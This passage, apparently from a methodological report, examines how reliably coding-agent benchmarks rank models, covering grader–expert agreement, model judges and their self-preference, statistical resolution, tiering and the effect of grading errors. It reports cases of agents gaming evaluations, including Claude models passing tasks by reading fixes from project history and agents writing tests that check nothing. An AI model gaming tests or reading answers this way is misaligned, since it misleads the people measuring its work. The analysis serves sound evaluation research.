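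The 2025 result of zero acceptances out of four is compatible with the 39% acceptance rate of 2026, since four rejections in a row would happen about 14% of the time even if the true rate were 39%. The 2025 reviewers also counted missing tests as a fault, and the human solutions in that study changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample. The 2026 study is better evidence about SWE-bench Verified because it used maintainers as reviewers, hid the source of the patches and measured how often the same reviewers rejected human work.

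### Agreement on 100 patches

A difference between two acceptance rates doesn't show how often the grader and the expert agree on individual patches. Measuring that requires expert verdicts on failed patches as well as passing ones. Here is an example with 100 invented patches:

| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes** | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| **Grader fails** | 5 | 25 | 30 |
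| **Total** | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The two agree on 40 + 25 = 65 patches, so raw agreement is 65%. But they would often agree by luck. If the grader passed 70% of patches at random and the expert accepted 45% at random, they would both say yes to 0.70 × 0.45 = 31.5% of patches and both say no to 0.30 × 0.55 = 16.5%, which makes 48%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they use:

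κ = (0.65 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.33

Kappa does not show the direction of the disagreements, so a study should publish the whole table. Here the grader is more lenient than the experts in 30 cases and stricter in five.

A kappa of 0.33 may be no worse than the agreement among developers working alone. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, describe an experiment at Google in which three of the researchers judged 52 patches for five bugs. Each wrote a separate rubric, a list of what a valid fix has to do. Their kappa, calculated with a version of the measure for more than two people, was 0.31. They disagreed about the cause of a bug, about unnecessary changes and about requirements other than correct behaviour.

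Much of the disagreement came from the rubrics. When researchers judged the same patches again using a colleague's rubric, the kappa between their own first and second verdicts was only 0.35 to 0.49. The researchers then discussed their differences and wrote one shared rubric per bug. Three new reviewers using these rubrics reached a kappa of 0.66, which may be too high because they judged the same 52 patches the researchers had discussed. If a shared rubric contains a mistake, every reviewer will also repeat it.

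### The order of models

Low agreement on single patches does not have to change the ranking of models. Suppose four models each submit 100 patches:

| Model | Both accept | Grader only | Expert only | Neither | Grader's score | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 5 | 15 | 80% | 55% |
| B | 40 | 30 | 5 | 25 | 70% | 45% |
| C | 30 | 30 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 35% |
| D | 27 | 48 | 3 | 22 | 75% | 30% |

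For models A, B and C, the grader and the expert disagree on 35 of 100 patches, but both rank A above B and B above C because the grader's score is 25 points higher than the expert's for each model. For model D, the grader's score is 45 points higher, so D ranks second by the grader's scores and last by the expert's.

GPT-5 may be a real example of a model like D. METR converted both sets of verdicts into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

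| Model | Patches that passed the grader | Horizon by the grader | Horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 has the second-longest time horizon by the grader's verdicts but is level with the weakest model by the maintainers'. The rank correlation between the two sets of horizons is about 0.46, though five models are too few to conclude much from it. The horizons are also unstable, because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate. Still, GPT-5's lower rank by the maintainers' verdicts is consistent with their low opinion of its code quality.

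*SWE-Together* (2026) reports a much closer match between scores and a measure of user satisfaction. It ran seven models on 109 interactive tasks, twice each, and counted how often the user had to correct the agent. Models with higher pass rates needed fewer corrections, with a correlation of −0.92. With only seven models, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.54 to −0.99. Both measures come from the same sessions, and an agent that is failing a task will get more corrections. The result is good evidence that the two measures are correlated within this benchmark, but it doesn't show that independent experts would rank the models the same way.

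### Model judges and quality rubrics

Maintainers' time is expensive, so many benchmarks have a language model apply the experts' criteria instead. It matters how carefully anyone has compared the model's verdicts with people's.

In one of the more careful comparisons, Shi and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a rubric for each bug. Developers had to correct 44 of the 50 drafts, and the model then used the rubrics to judge 115 patches that had passed their tests. The kappa between the model's verdicts and the human consensus was 0.57. The model accepted 93% of the valid patches, but 35% of the patches it accepted were invalid. The abstract also gives a kappa of 0.75, but this covers only the 70% of patches on which all three human reviewers agreed from the start, so 0.57 is a better guide to how the model would do on a whole benchmark. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*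 (2026), kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.38 when the model used uncorrected rubrics.

Checking a grader against human judgement validates it only for the kind of work checked. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) first tested its judge on 292 human-labelled cases, with submissions from conventional software tools. The judge accepted none of the bad submissions and 64.6% of the good ones, so its scores looked like a safe lower bound. But it accepted four of the five language-model submissions that failed a simple check of the code's structure.

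Judges can be inconsistent too. In *WitnessGym* (2026), two model judges labelled each of 1,400 patches three times, and any two labels for the same patch matched only about 60% of the time. When the judges compared pairs of patches, swapping the order changed their choice about a third of the time. They were right only about half the time, so they were probably close to guessing and should be more consistent on easier questions. *SecProbe* (2026) has a model rate every patch twice and sends a patch to an expert if the two ratings differ by more than 20 points out of 100. Experts reviewed 41 of 353 patches and judged 29 of those 41 incomplete. This saves a lot of work, but it misses any mistake the model makes both times.

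Some newer benchmarks grade quality as well as correctness. One is Lu and colleagues' FrontierCode, made by the AI company Cognition, in which maintainers write the criteria for each of 150 tasks. Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails one scores zero. The others, such as readability, only affect the size of the score. Tests and scripts check whatever they can, and a language model grades the rest. To test the criteria, each task's author tries to get a bad solution accepted, writes an unusual but valid solution, and writes four other solutions that should earn different scores.

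Cognition says maintainers would approve any patch that meets the criteria. Blind reviews of passing patches, ideally by maintainers who did not write the criteria, could test this claim. The company advertises an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, but elsewhere in the same post it applies the 81% figure to all grading errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, so scores need to be reported with their version number.

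Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* reports a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" solve rate. The basic rate counts runs that pass all the prepared tests and a further set that an AI agent, following experts' instructions, adapts to each solution. To count as tasteful, a solution must also score above 0.5 on a rubric, be less than twice as long as it should be, and score more than 2 out of 5 both for following the project's practices and for taste compared with an expert's solution.

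The quality requirements can reverse the order of models, as three neighbouring entries on Snorkel AI's leaderboard show.

| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 35.8% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 44.2% | 14.7% |

The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 95. If 95 is the sample size, GLM-5.2 leads Gemini 3.7 Flash by only three tasteful solves, which could easily be chance.

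Snorkel AI says it vetted the test-adapting agent on solutions known to be good or bad, and describes its taste judge as "calibrated against human reviewers". Readers also need to know how often the judge and the reviewers agree on patches not used in the calibration.

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) lets agents write their own tests for new features in a numerical computing framework, so an agent could pass by writing tests that check nothing. A panel of judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, read all 1,393 runs and looked for signs of this and three similar tricks. They did not judge whether the code was correct or well written, so the panel is no substitute for an expert's opinion of a patch. Yan and Kjolstad compare the judges with each other, but not with people.

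The two judges had a kappa of 0.37. On the 199 runs by GPT-5.5 itself, they agreed 95.5% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.17. Both judges considered nearly all of these runs clean, so chance alone would produce about 94.6% agreement. Raw agreement or kappa alone would be misleading here, because the judges disagreed on only about nine runs but agreed barely more often than chance would predict.

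For most agents, a verdict counted only when both judges agreed. This left 112 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 199 runs, and 5.4% of those 112 were adversarial. The true share could be quite different, since the excluded runs were hard to judge.

### Judges that favour their own family

A model judge may be too generous to its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this on code by turning the hidden tests of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, into yes-or-no criteria. Twelve models solved the problems and then judged one another's solutions without running the tests. The bias ratio for a judge is

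R = (share of its own failures that it marks as passes) / (average share for models from other families)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's ratio was 20.2, gpt-oss-120B's was 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8, while Qwen3 235B showed no significant bias. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so even a highly accurate judge can distort the comparison between its own model and a rival.

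A model that misunderstands a problem while solving it will probably misunderstand it again while judging, so it may pass its own wrong solutions without favouring them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that many measurements mix self-preference with the judge's ability at the task. Pombal and colleagues tried to control for this by comparing solutions that were about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and in the easiest group it made no such mistakes about its own work. The cause hardly matters for a ranking, because the model gets undeserved passes either way.

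Hiding the author's name is easy but may not be enough to prevent bias. In a medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding names removed only about 8% of the bias. By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that self-preference disappeared without names when models judged lists of story elements, which carry no personal style, and that labels alone shifted the scores. Code carries a style, and a solution also contains its author's misunderstandings, so the medical result probably applies better to code.

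Using judges from several model families helps more. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on instruction-following, a majority vote among judges from five families reduced judges' bias towards their own outputs but did not remove it. TensorBench instead uses only the other company's judge for runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. This rule doesn't cover older models from the same companies, although Pombal and colleagues found that judges can also favour related models.

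### Designing a comparison with experts

In a study of a benchmark's grader, reviewers should first judge whether the patch fulfils the request, and only then whether they would merge it. Their answers to the first question can reveal grading errors, and their answers to the second add information about qualities the tests don't measure. Reviewers also need a way to say that the request is too unclear for them to judge the patch.

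All the models should attempt the same tasks, and the sample should include failed submissions. If experts review equal numbers of passes and failures, the analysis has to weight the results by each group's share of the full set, because most benchmarks don't produce equal numbers. Suppose the grader passed 700 of 1,000 submissions, and experts review 100 passes and 100 failures. If they accept 57 of the passes and 17 of the failures, their acceptance rate in the sample is 37% and the kappa between grader and experts is 0.40. After weighting, the estimated acceptance rate for the full set is 0.7 × 57% + 0.3 × 17% = 45%, and the kappa is 0.32.

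Reviewers should not know who wrote a patch or whether it passed the grader. Whoever prepares the patches should remove debugging files and other obvious signs of authorship from human and AI patches alike. Asking reviewers afterwards to guess who wrote each patch tests whether the blinding worked.

At least three people should review each patch independently, using a shared rubric that developers have checked against the request. The study should keep their original votes, because a verdict reached in discussion doesn't show how much they disagreed. If a project has only one reviewer, nobody can separate that person's standards from the project's.

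The sample should include human patches as controls, which give *s* in the formula above, and patches with known faults, which give *f*. At METR's acceptance rate of 68%, estimating the baseline to within 7 percentage points takes about 170 human patches. Patches that the reviewers' project has never published are best because reviewers cannot recognise them. The final result should account for the uncertainty in both rates.

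Letting agents revise their work once after a review would bring the study closer to real development. The study should report separate results for before and after the revision, because the original benchmark score measures only the first attempt.

A model judge can then extend the study to more submissions, if researchers have tested it on expert verdicts it has not seen. They should report the judge's errors separately for each model family, because an average over all models can hide a large bias towards one of them.

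## How small a difference between models a benchmark can detect

Even with a perfect grader, chance can put two models in the wrong order. An agent that solves a task in one run may fail it in the next, and a different but equally reasonable set of tasks would give different scores. A benchmark's resolution is the smallest difference between two systems that it can distinguish from this random variation.

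### Luck in the runs and luck in the tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and the agents often solved a task in one run but failed it in another. In one harness, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in an average run. Over five runs, it would solve 76.2% of them at least once but only 49.1% every time, so it would solve about 27% in some runs but not all. Most of this variation averages out over 500 tasks, and the score's standard deviation between runs was only 1.1 points. The runs still differed when the researchers set a model's temperature to zero, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word.

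The choice of tasks usually adds more uncertainty than variation between runs. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 tasks that engineers had written for codebases they know. Each model attempted every task five times and could earn partial credit. The 95% intervals around a model's score were ±3.3 to ±5.5 points for the choice of tasks and ±0.4 to ±1.9 points for variation between runs. The intervals for variation between runs apply to an average of five runs, and would be about 2.2 times as wide (√5) for a single run.

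The Devstral-2 figures suggest a similar split for pass-or-fail grading. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen tasks in one run, the variance of its score has two parts:

p(1 − p) / n = variance from the choice of tasks + variance between runs

With *p* = 0.635 and *n* = 500, the total standard deviation is 2.15 points. Variation between runs accounts for about a quarter of the variance (1.1² / 2.15² ≈ 0.26), so even an unlimited number of runs would only reduce the standard deviation to about 1.85 points.

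Repeated runs help most in comparing two systems on one fixed set of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Bjarnason et al., 2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Detecting half the difference takes four times as many runs because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

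When two models attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard task tends to lower both scores, so some of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out in the comparison. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% (±3.7) and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0% (±4.3). These intervals overlap, but when Vrdoljak and colleagues compared the two models task by task, the interval for the difference ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points, which excludes zero. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined 40 pairs of language models and found that a paired test typically needs less than half as many tasks as the usual formula for separate samples gives.

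For pass-or-fail verdicts, the standard paired test is McNemar's exact test, which counts only the tasks where the two verdicts differ. The formula given for Datacurve's ten-task harness check covers the case where every disagreement favours the same side. More generally, if two models get different verdicts on *m* tasks, and the model with fewer wins among these tasks wins *c* of them, the two-sided p-value is:

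p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, c)] / 2^m

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* tasks from *m*, and any result above 1 counts as 1.

If two models differ on 61 of 500 tasks, the possible results include these:

| Split of the 61 tasks | Lead in tasks | Lead in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 to 30 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 36 to 25 | 11 | 2.2 | 0.20 |
| 38 to 23 | 15 | 3.0 | 0.07 |
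| 39 to 22 | 17 | 3.4 | 0.04 |

The leading model must therefore lead by at least 17 tasks, or 3.4 points, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test would still miss a true difference of exactly that size about half the time, because chance would often make the observed lead smaller. For the test to detect a difference four times in five, the true difference has to be about 4.5 points.

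On a smaller benchmark, one model's lead over another has to be larger to be detectable. The next table assumes one run per model and the same rate of disagreement, 12.2% of tasks, though the real rate varies between benchmarks and pairs of models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Expected disagreements | Smallest significant lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 | 14 | 10 tasks (8.8 points) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 61 | 17 tasks (3.4 points) |
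| SWE-Bench Pro, public | 731 | 89 | 21 tasks (2.9 points) |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 280 | 34 tasks (1.5 points) |

Vrdoljak and colleagues report that four of their seven models, each from a different company, scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE version 1.1, a range equivalent to a single task.

### Neighbours on the SWE-bench leaderboards

In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu and colleagues applied McNemar's exact test to each pair of adjacent entries among the top thirty on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The median pair had different outcomes on 61 tasks, but the median gap in score was one task. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. Entries up to five ranks apart didn't differ significantly either.

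The same test found significant differences in 14 of 23 pairs of neighbouring entries on the full SWE-bench, whose leaderboard is called the Test split. The benchmark's larger size, 2,294 tasks, explains only part of this. Its entries are also more spread out. The 24 scores range from 0.2% to 52.6%, with a median gap of 42 tasks between neighbours, while the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified lie within 8.8 points of each other.

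SWE-bench Verified can still distinguish entries that are further apart. Of the 435 pairs among the top thirty, 194 differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons and 41 did afterwards.

Random variation between runs may cause much of the disagreement between neighbouring systems on the leaderboard. Devstral-2's standard deviation of 1.1 points implies that two of its own runs would give different results on about 12% of tasks (2 × 500 × 0.011² ≈ 0.12), about the same rate as for two neighbouring systems. Stronger systems may be more consistent than Devstral-2, but repeated runs could still make these comparisons noticeably more precise.

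*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a paired test on single runs describes only those runs and cannot establish that two methods differ. This is too strict if luck on one task is independent of luck on the next, because the tasks on which the two methods get different results already reflect that luck. But the warning is right when something affects a whole run, such as a provider outage, or when a team submits the best of several runs.

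### Tasks that distinguish the leaders

Liu and colleagues define the *effective size* of a benchmark for a group of systems as the number of tasks that at least one system solves and at least one fails. For the ten highest-scoring entries on SWE-bench Verified, the effective size is 164, because all ten solve 285 of the 500 tasks and all ten fail another 51. The top two entries solve 396 tasks each and differ on only 36, with each solving 18 that the other fails.

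A benchmark's effective size depends on which systems it is used to compare. Across all 134 leaderboard entries, 94% of the tasks distinguish at least two systems. Many tasks that separate weak systems from strong ones are useless for comparing the strong systems with each other, because all the strong systems solve them.

Removing uninformative tasks widens the gaps between models' scores but doesn't make those gaps more certain. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty models on the 209 tasks that distinguish the top twenty, the spread grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. Models next to each other in the ranking still did not differ significantly, because McNemar's test already excludes tasks on which both models get the same result.

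### Tiers and the meaning of a non-significant gap

A leaderboard can report tiers instead of ranks. Liu and colleagues start at the top and compare each entry with the leader of the current tier. An entry that is significantly worse than the leader starts a new tier. This rule divides the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified into tiers of 8, 12 and 10 entries, or into two tiers of 19 and 11 after correcting for the number of significance tests.

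Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, point out that comparing entries with the leader produces too many tiers, because the leader has the best of many noisy scores and has probably been lucky. Their method instead tests all pairs together. It shuffles the agents' labels within each task many times to estimate how large the biggest difference between any two agents would be by chance. In simulations with ten equally good agents, this method wrongly split them into tiers 3% to 6% of the time, compared with 11% to 24% for a common correction applied only to the comparisons with tier leaders.

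With this stricter method, 23 of the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified belong to the first tier, including all of the top ten, whose scores span 3.6 points. In September 2024, the top ten spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also form a single tier. The number of tiers is uncertain, though. When Dong and colleagues redrew the SWE-bench Verified tasks at random, the top ten split into two tiers in 59% of the draws.

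Two systems in the same tier may still differ in quality. If two models split 61 disagreements 31 to 30, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.9 to +3.3 points. Either model could be 2 points better, and this test would probably not detect it. Claiming that two models are equal requires the same margin check as in the harness experiment.

Tier boundaries can also mislead. A boundary means only that the entries below it differ significantly from the leader of the tier above. In the three-tier version, the last entry in the first tier solved 382 tasks, which is 14 fewer than the leader of that tier but only four more than the first entry in the second tier, which solved 378.

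### When more tasks help

More tasks of the same kind would separate the leading entries only in enormous numbers. If the rate of disagreement and the relative lead stay the same, a benchmark has to grow by a factor of about

k = 1.96² × m / (lead)²

before the lead becomes significant. For a pair with 54 disagreements and a lead of two tasks, *k* is about 52, which means about 26,000 tasks instead of 500. This calculation also assumes that the two-task lead is real, though it could easily be luck.

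A benchmark with different tasks could need far fewer of them. If the pair still disagreed on 54 of every 500 tasks but one model won 60% of those disagreements, about 900 tasks would be enough. Liu and colleagues suggest judging new tasks by whether they produce this kind of imbalance. But choosing tasks on which a particular model wins would decide the ranking in advance, so it is safer to add new kinds of work, or harder work, without looking at which model benefits.

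Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, explain why even an unlimited number of tasks may not be enough to rank models. They analysed about 30,000 trials from nine agent benchmarks, several of which do not concern programming. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how well a ranking would hold up with new tasks and new harnesses:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

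*M* is the variance from lasting differences between models. *T* is the variance from some models being better at particular tasks, *H* from some being better in particular harnesses, and *E* from everything else. The benchmark has *t* tasks and *h* harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain *t* but leaves *H*/*h* unchanged.

On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified with two harnesses, the estimated reliability was 0.543, and adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise it only to 0.552. The largest gain from adding tasks on any of the nine benchmarks was about 0.10. More tasks therefore help when the main source of error is which tasks were chosen, but not when the models' ranking depends on the harness. These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses.

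Reliability on the same 50 tasks was 0.993 for ranking fixed combinations of model and harness. The figure is high because it covers systems of very different strength, which are easy to tell apart, so it is compatible with ties at the top of the leaderboard. Liu and colleagues found that a related measure of consistency was 0.994 across all 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified but 0.475 across the top ten.

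A benchmark can also detect smaller differences if it records more than a pass or a fail. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, four of the seven models earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. With partial credit, their scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three. Dong and colleagues recommend measuring a quantity such as running time, but they found a suitable one in only 18 of the 89 tests in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and in none of the 30 tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified.

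### Why a small subset can keep the order and lose the winner

Running fewer tasks often has little effect on the overall ranking. Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew random tasks from each of their nine benchmarks and compared the resulting ranking of 54 models with the ranking from all the tasks.

| Tasks per benchmark | Mean rank correlation | Same model in first place | Mean change in rank |
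|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.790 | 64.0% | 7.2 places |
| 15 | 0.932 | 83.4% | 4.1 places |
| 30 | 0.976 | 99.0% | 2.4 places |

With 15 tasks per benchmark, evaluation cost 82% less and the rank correlation was 0.932, where 1 means an identical order. Yet the subset put a different model first about one time in six. The correlation is high because most of the 54 models are far apart, and a few tasks are enough to tell a weak model from a strong one. Mistakes in ordering the top models barely lower it. If a subset reversed the top ten and kept the other 44 models in place, the correlation would still be 0.987.

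In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) found that random subsets of about 20 tasks from the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified gave rank correlations from 0.695 to 0.977, depending on the tasks chosen. He recommends keeping the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, since tasks that nearly all agents solve or fail carry little information. Across seven benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the agents' ranking. Predictions of the full score were much less reliable than predictions of the ranking.

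This selection rule works for ranking the whole field, but it may choose the wrong tasks for comparing the leaders, because every current leader may solve a task that half of all past agents solved. Subsets are useful for deciding which models to evaluate fully, and the close contenders should then attempt all the tasks.

### From verdicts to tiers

Anyone who runs a leaderboard can follow this procedure, and outsiders can too if the verdicts are public.

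1. Publish the verdict for every system, task and run. Ndzomga asks for a single table with columns for the agent, task, outcome, harness, model and date, because scattered log files are hard to reuse. The publisher should also state whether a missing verdict counts as a failure.
2. Compare each pair of systems on the tasks they share. With one run per system, use McNemar's exact test. With several runs, average the verdicts for each task first, because counting five runs of 100 tasks as 500 separate tasks would exaggerate the certainty. Then swap the two systems' results on randomly chosen tasks, many times over, and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.
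3. Check whether related tasks make the result look too certain. Kotawala found that 4 of 9 neighbouring pairs on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell short of his standard for resolution. The number rose to 6 when he took into account that questions on the same subject are related. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, so a similar check by project makes sense there.
4. Correct for the number of comparisons. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and at the 5% level about two of these would look different by chance even if all ten systems were equal. Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/45, the next below 0.05/44, and so on, and stops at the first failure. With 61 disagreements out of 500 tasks, a pair would need a lead of 27 tasks (5.4 points) to pass the first of these thresholds.
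5. Report the tiers and the exact rule that produced them, and show whether another reasonable rule would change them. Give an interval for the difference between any two systems that readers are likely to choose between, so that they can see how large an undetected difference might be.

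## Whether a benchmark with grading errors still ranks models correctly

Grading errors nearly always distort scores. They can also put two models in the wrong order, mainly when the grader makes errors more often for one model than for the other.

### Equal errors

Let *p* be the share of tasks that a model truly solves. The grader passes a share *a* of the model's wrong submissions (the false acceptance rate) and fails a share *b* of its correct ones (the false rejection rate). The observed score *q* is then:

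q = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

If every model has the same *a* and *b*, and the two add up to less than 1, a model with a higher *p* always gets a higher *q*. The models stay in the correct order, but the gap between any two shrinks to 1 − *a* − *b* times its true size. If *a* and *b* added up to exactly 1, every model would get the same score.

For an illustration, take a = 8.5% and b = 24%. These are Datacurve's figures for SWE-Bench Pro, read here as error rates.

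| True solve rate | Observed score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.5% |
| 40% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 69.3% |
| 100% | 76.0% |

Gaps between models' scores shrink to 67.5% of their true size, so a true lead of 10 points is measured as 6.75 points. If the random variation stays the same, detecting the smaller gap takes 1 / 0.675² ≈ 2.2 times as many tasks.

The factor of 2.2 depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose two models each solve about 70% of the tasks and differ on 12% of them. If the errors come from faulty tasks that give every model the same verdict, which is roughly what happens when a hidden test checks for a value nobody could guess, those tasks don't help distinguish the models, and the benchmark needs only about 1.5 times as many tasks (1 / 0.675). If the errors instead affect each submission independently, which is roughly what happens when a test fails at random, the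 verdicts would differ on about 36% of tasks, mostly because of grading errors, and the benchmark would need about 6.5 times as many.

The table also gives reason to doubt that the error rates are equal across models. If the grader rejected 24% of every model's correct solutions (*b* = 24%), no model could score above 76%, yet OpenAI reports a top score of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Either the true rejection rate is below 24%, or the grader rejects a smaller share of correct solutions from the strongest models than from the others.

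### Unequal errors

A modest difference in rejection rates is enough to reverse two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True solve rate | 70% | 66% |
| False rejection rate | 24% | 18% |
| Points lost to false rejections | 16.8 | 11.9 |
| False acceptance rate | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Points gained from false acceptances | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Observed score | 55.8% | 57.0% |

Model A is four points better than Model B but scores more than a point lower. B ranks above A whenever B's rejection rate is below about 19.9%, so a difference of roughly four points in the rejection rates cancels a true lead of four points.

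More generally, write Δ for A's value minus B's, and let *p*, *a* and *b* stand for the averages of the two models:

observed gap = (1 − a − b)Δp + (1 − p)Δa − pΔb

In the example this is 0.705 × 4 − 0.68 × 6 ≈ −1.3 points. An auditor can also use the formula to decide which kind of grading error to look for first. For two models that solve about 90% of the tasks, a one-point difference in rejection rates shifts the gap by 0.9 points, while a one-point difference in acceptance rates shifts it by only 0.1. Near the bottom of a leaderboard, where models solve few tasks, differences in acceptance rates matter more.

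Ruling out such differences takes a lot of data. An auditor who samples each model separately needs about 1,600 correct submissions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-percentage-point difference between two rejection rates near 21%. That is more than the number of tasks in SWE-bench Verified or in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. An auditor who compares the models on the same tasks would need fewer submissions, because many faulty tests affect both models.

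### Why error rates differ between models

One reason is that models that remember the published fixes pass more of the tests that require unstated names, which lowers their *b*.

Coding style can also affect how models rank. VentureBeat describes a SWE-Bench Pro task in which the gold patch reorganised a private helper function. One agent correctly wrote the same logic inline, but failed because the tests import a name that exists only in the gold patch. A model that usually writes logic inline will have more correct solutions marked wrong than one that tends to create helpers.

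A model's coding style also affects how often a grader accepts its incorrect solutions. Datacurve's review of DeepSWE trials found that Claude models often implement only one of two parallel behaviours, such as the synchronous version of a feature but not the asynchronous one. GPT-5.5 missed stated behaviours less often than any other configuration. A weak test that checked only the synchronous version would probably pass more incorrect solutions from Claude models than from GPT-5.5.

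Cheating has a similar effect on a ranking, although the grader is right to pass copied code that works. In Datacurve's sample of SWE-Bench Pro trials, about 25% of Claude Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's came from reading the fix in the project history. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this.

Time limits penalise slow agents. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents more time on Terminal-Bench tasks. This closed a 20-point gap between harnesses running GPT-5.4 and reduced a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini to five points. If speed is part of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, a timeout is a fair failure and the original gaps were not errors.

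A model's rank can also depend on when it was tested. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and about 12 of these had broken because a software package, website or other outside resource changed after release. A model tested after such a change may fail a task that a model tested earlier could pass, even though nobody edited the task.

Audits rarely publish error rates for each model. *TestJack* reports its refutations by benchmark, so the 43.5% of DeepSWE passes it refuted could be spread evenly across the models or concentrated in a few. An even spread would lower the scores a lot but might not change the ranking.

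### Re-grading the top thirty

Dong and colleagues report such rates for the thirty highest-ranked entries on SWE-bench Verified. They treated the verdicts of the strengthened SWE-ABS tests as correct and checked how the ranking changed. The tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, and the rate ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. Chance alone would almost never produce this much variation (p < 0.0001). Dong and colleagues estimate the spread between agents at about two points, while neighbouring entries are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

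Of the 29 neighbouring pairs, 18 had different scores before re-grading. In 11 of those 18, the two agents' scores were inflated by significantly different amounts, and that difference was larger than the gap between the scores. Re-grading reversed the order of eight pairs. The rank correlation between the full old and new leaderboards (Kendall's τ) was 0.51, so roughly a quarter of all pairs changed order.

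As a control, Dong and colleagues removed the same share of each agent's passes at random. This also reversed about eight of the 18 pairs of neighbours, with a 95% range of four to 11. The eight reversals already observed are therefore not strong evidence that weak tests had misranked these agents. The original order of neighbours was mostly noise, and almost any change of this size would have reshuffled it.

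Re-grading shrank the first tier from 23 of the 30 entries to five. If the new verdicts are right, weak tests had obscured a real difference between a small leading group and the rest. Among the 18 entries that dropped out, only one of the 153 pairs differed significantly. No neighbouring pair anywhere in the list did, so re-grading did not make the individual ranks any more meaningful.

This result depends on the SWE-ABS tests. If some of them still require behaviour that nobody requested, they could penalise some agents more than others and create a false boundary between tiers.

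The re-grading also covers only passing patches, so it cannot restore correct work that the original tests rejected. There are no per-agent data on false rejections, so Dong and colleagues simulated them. Correcting for false rejections never separated two neighbouring agents when all agents had the same rate, between 5% and 25%, and did so in at most 9% of simulations when each agent had its own rate.

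### The case for graded credit

Dong and colleagues argue that much of the trouble comes from reducing each run to a pass or a fail. A program that barely meets the requirement then counts the same as one that runs ten times faster. Once the leading models pass nearly everything, the score can no longer show that one of them does better work.

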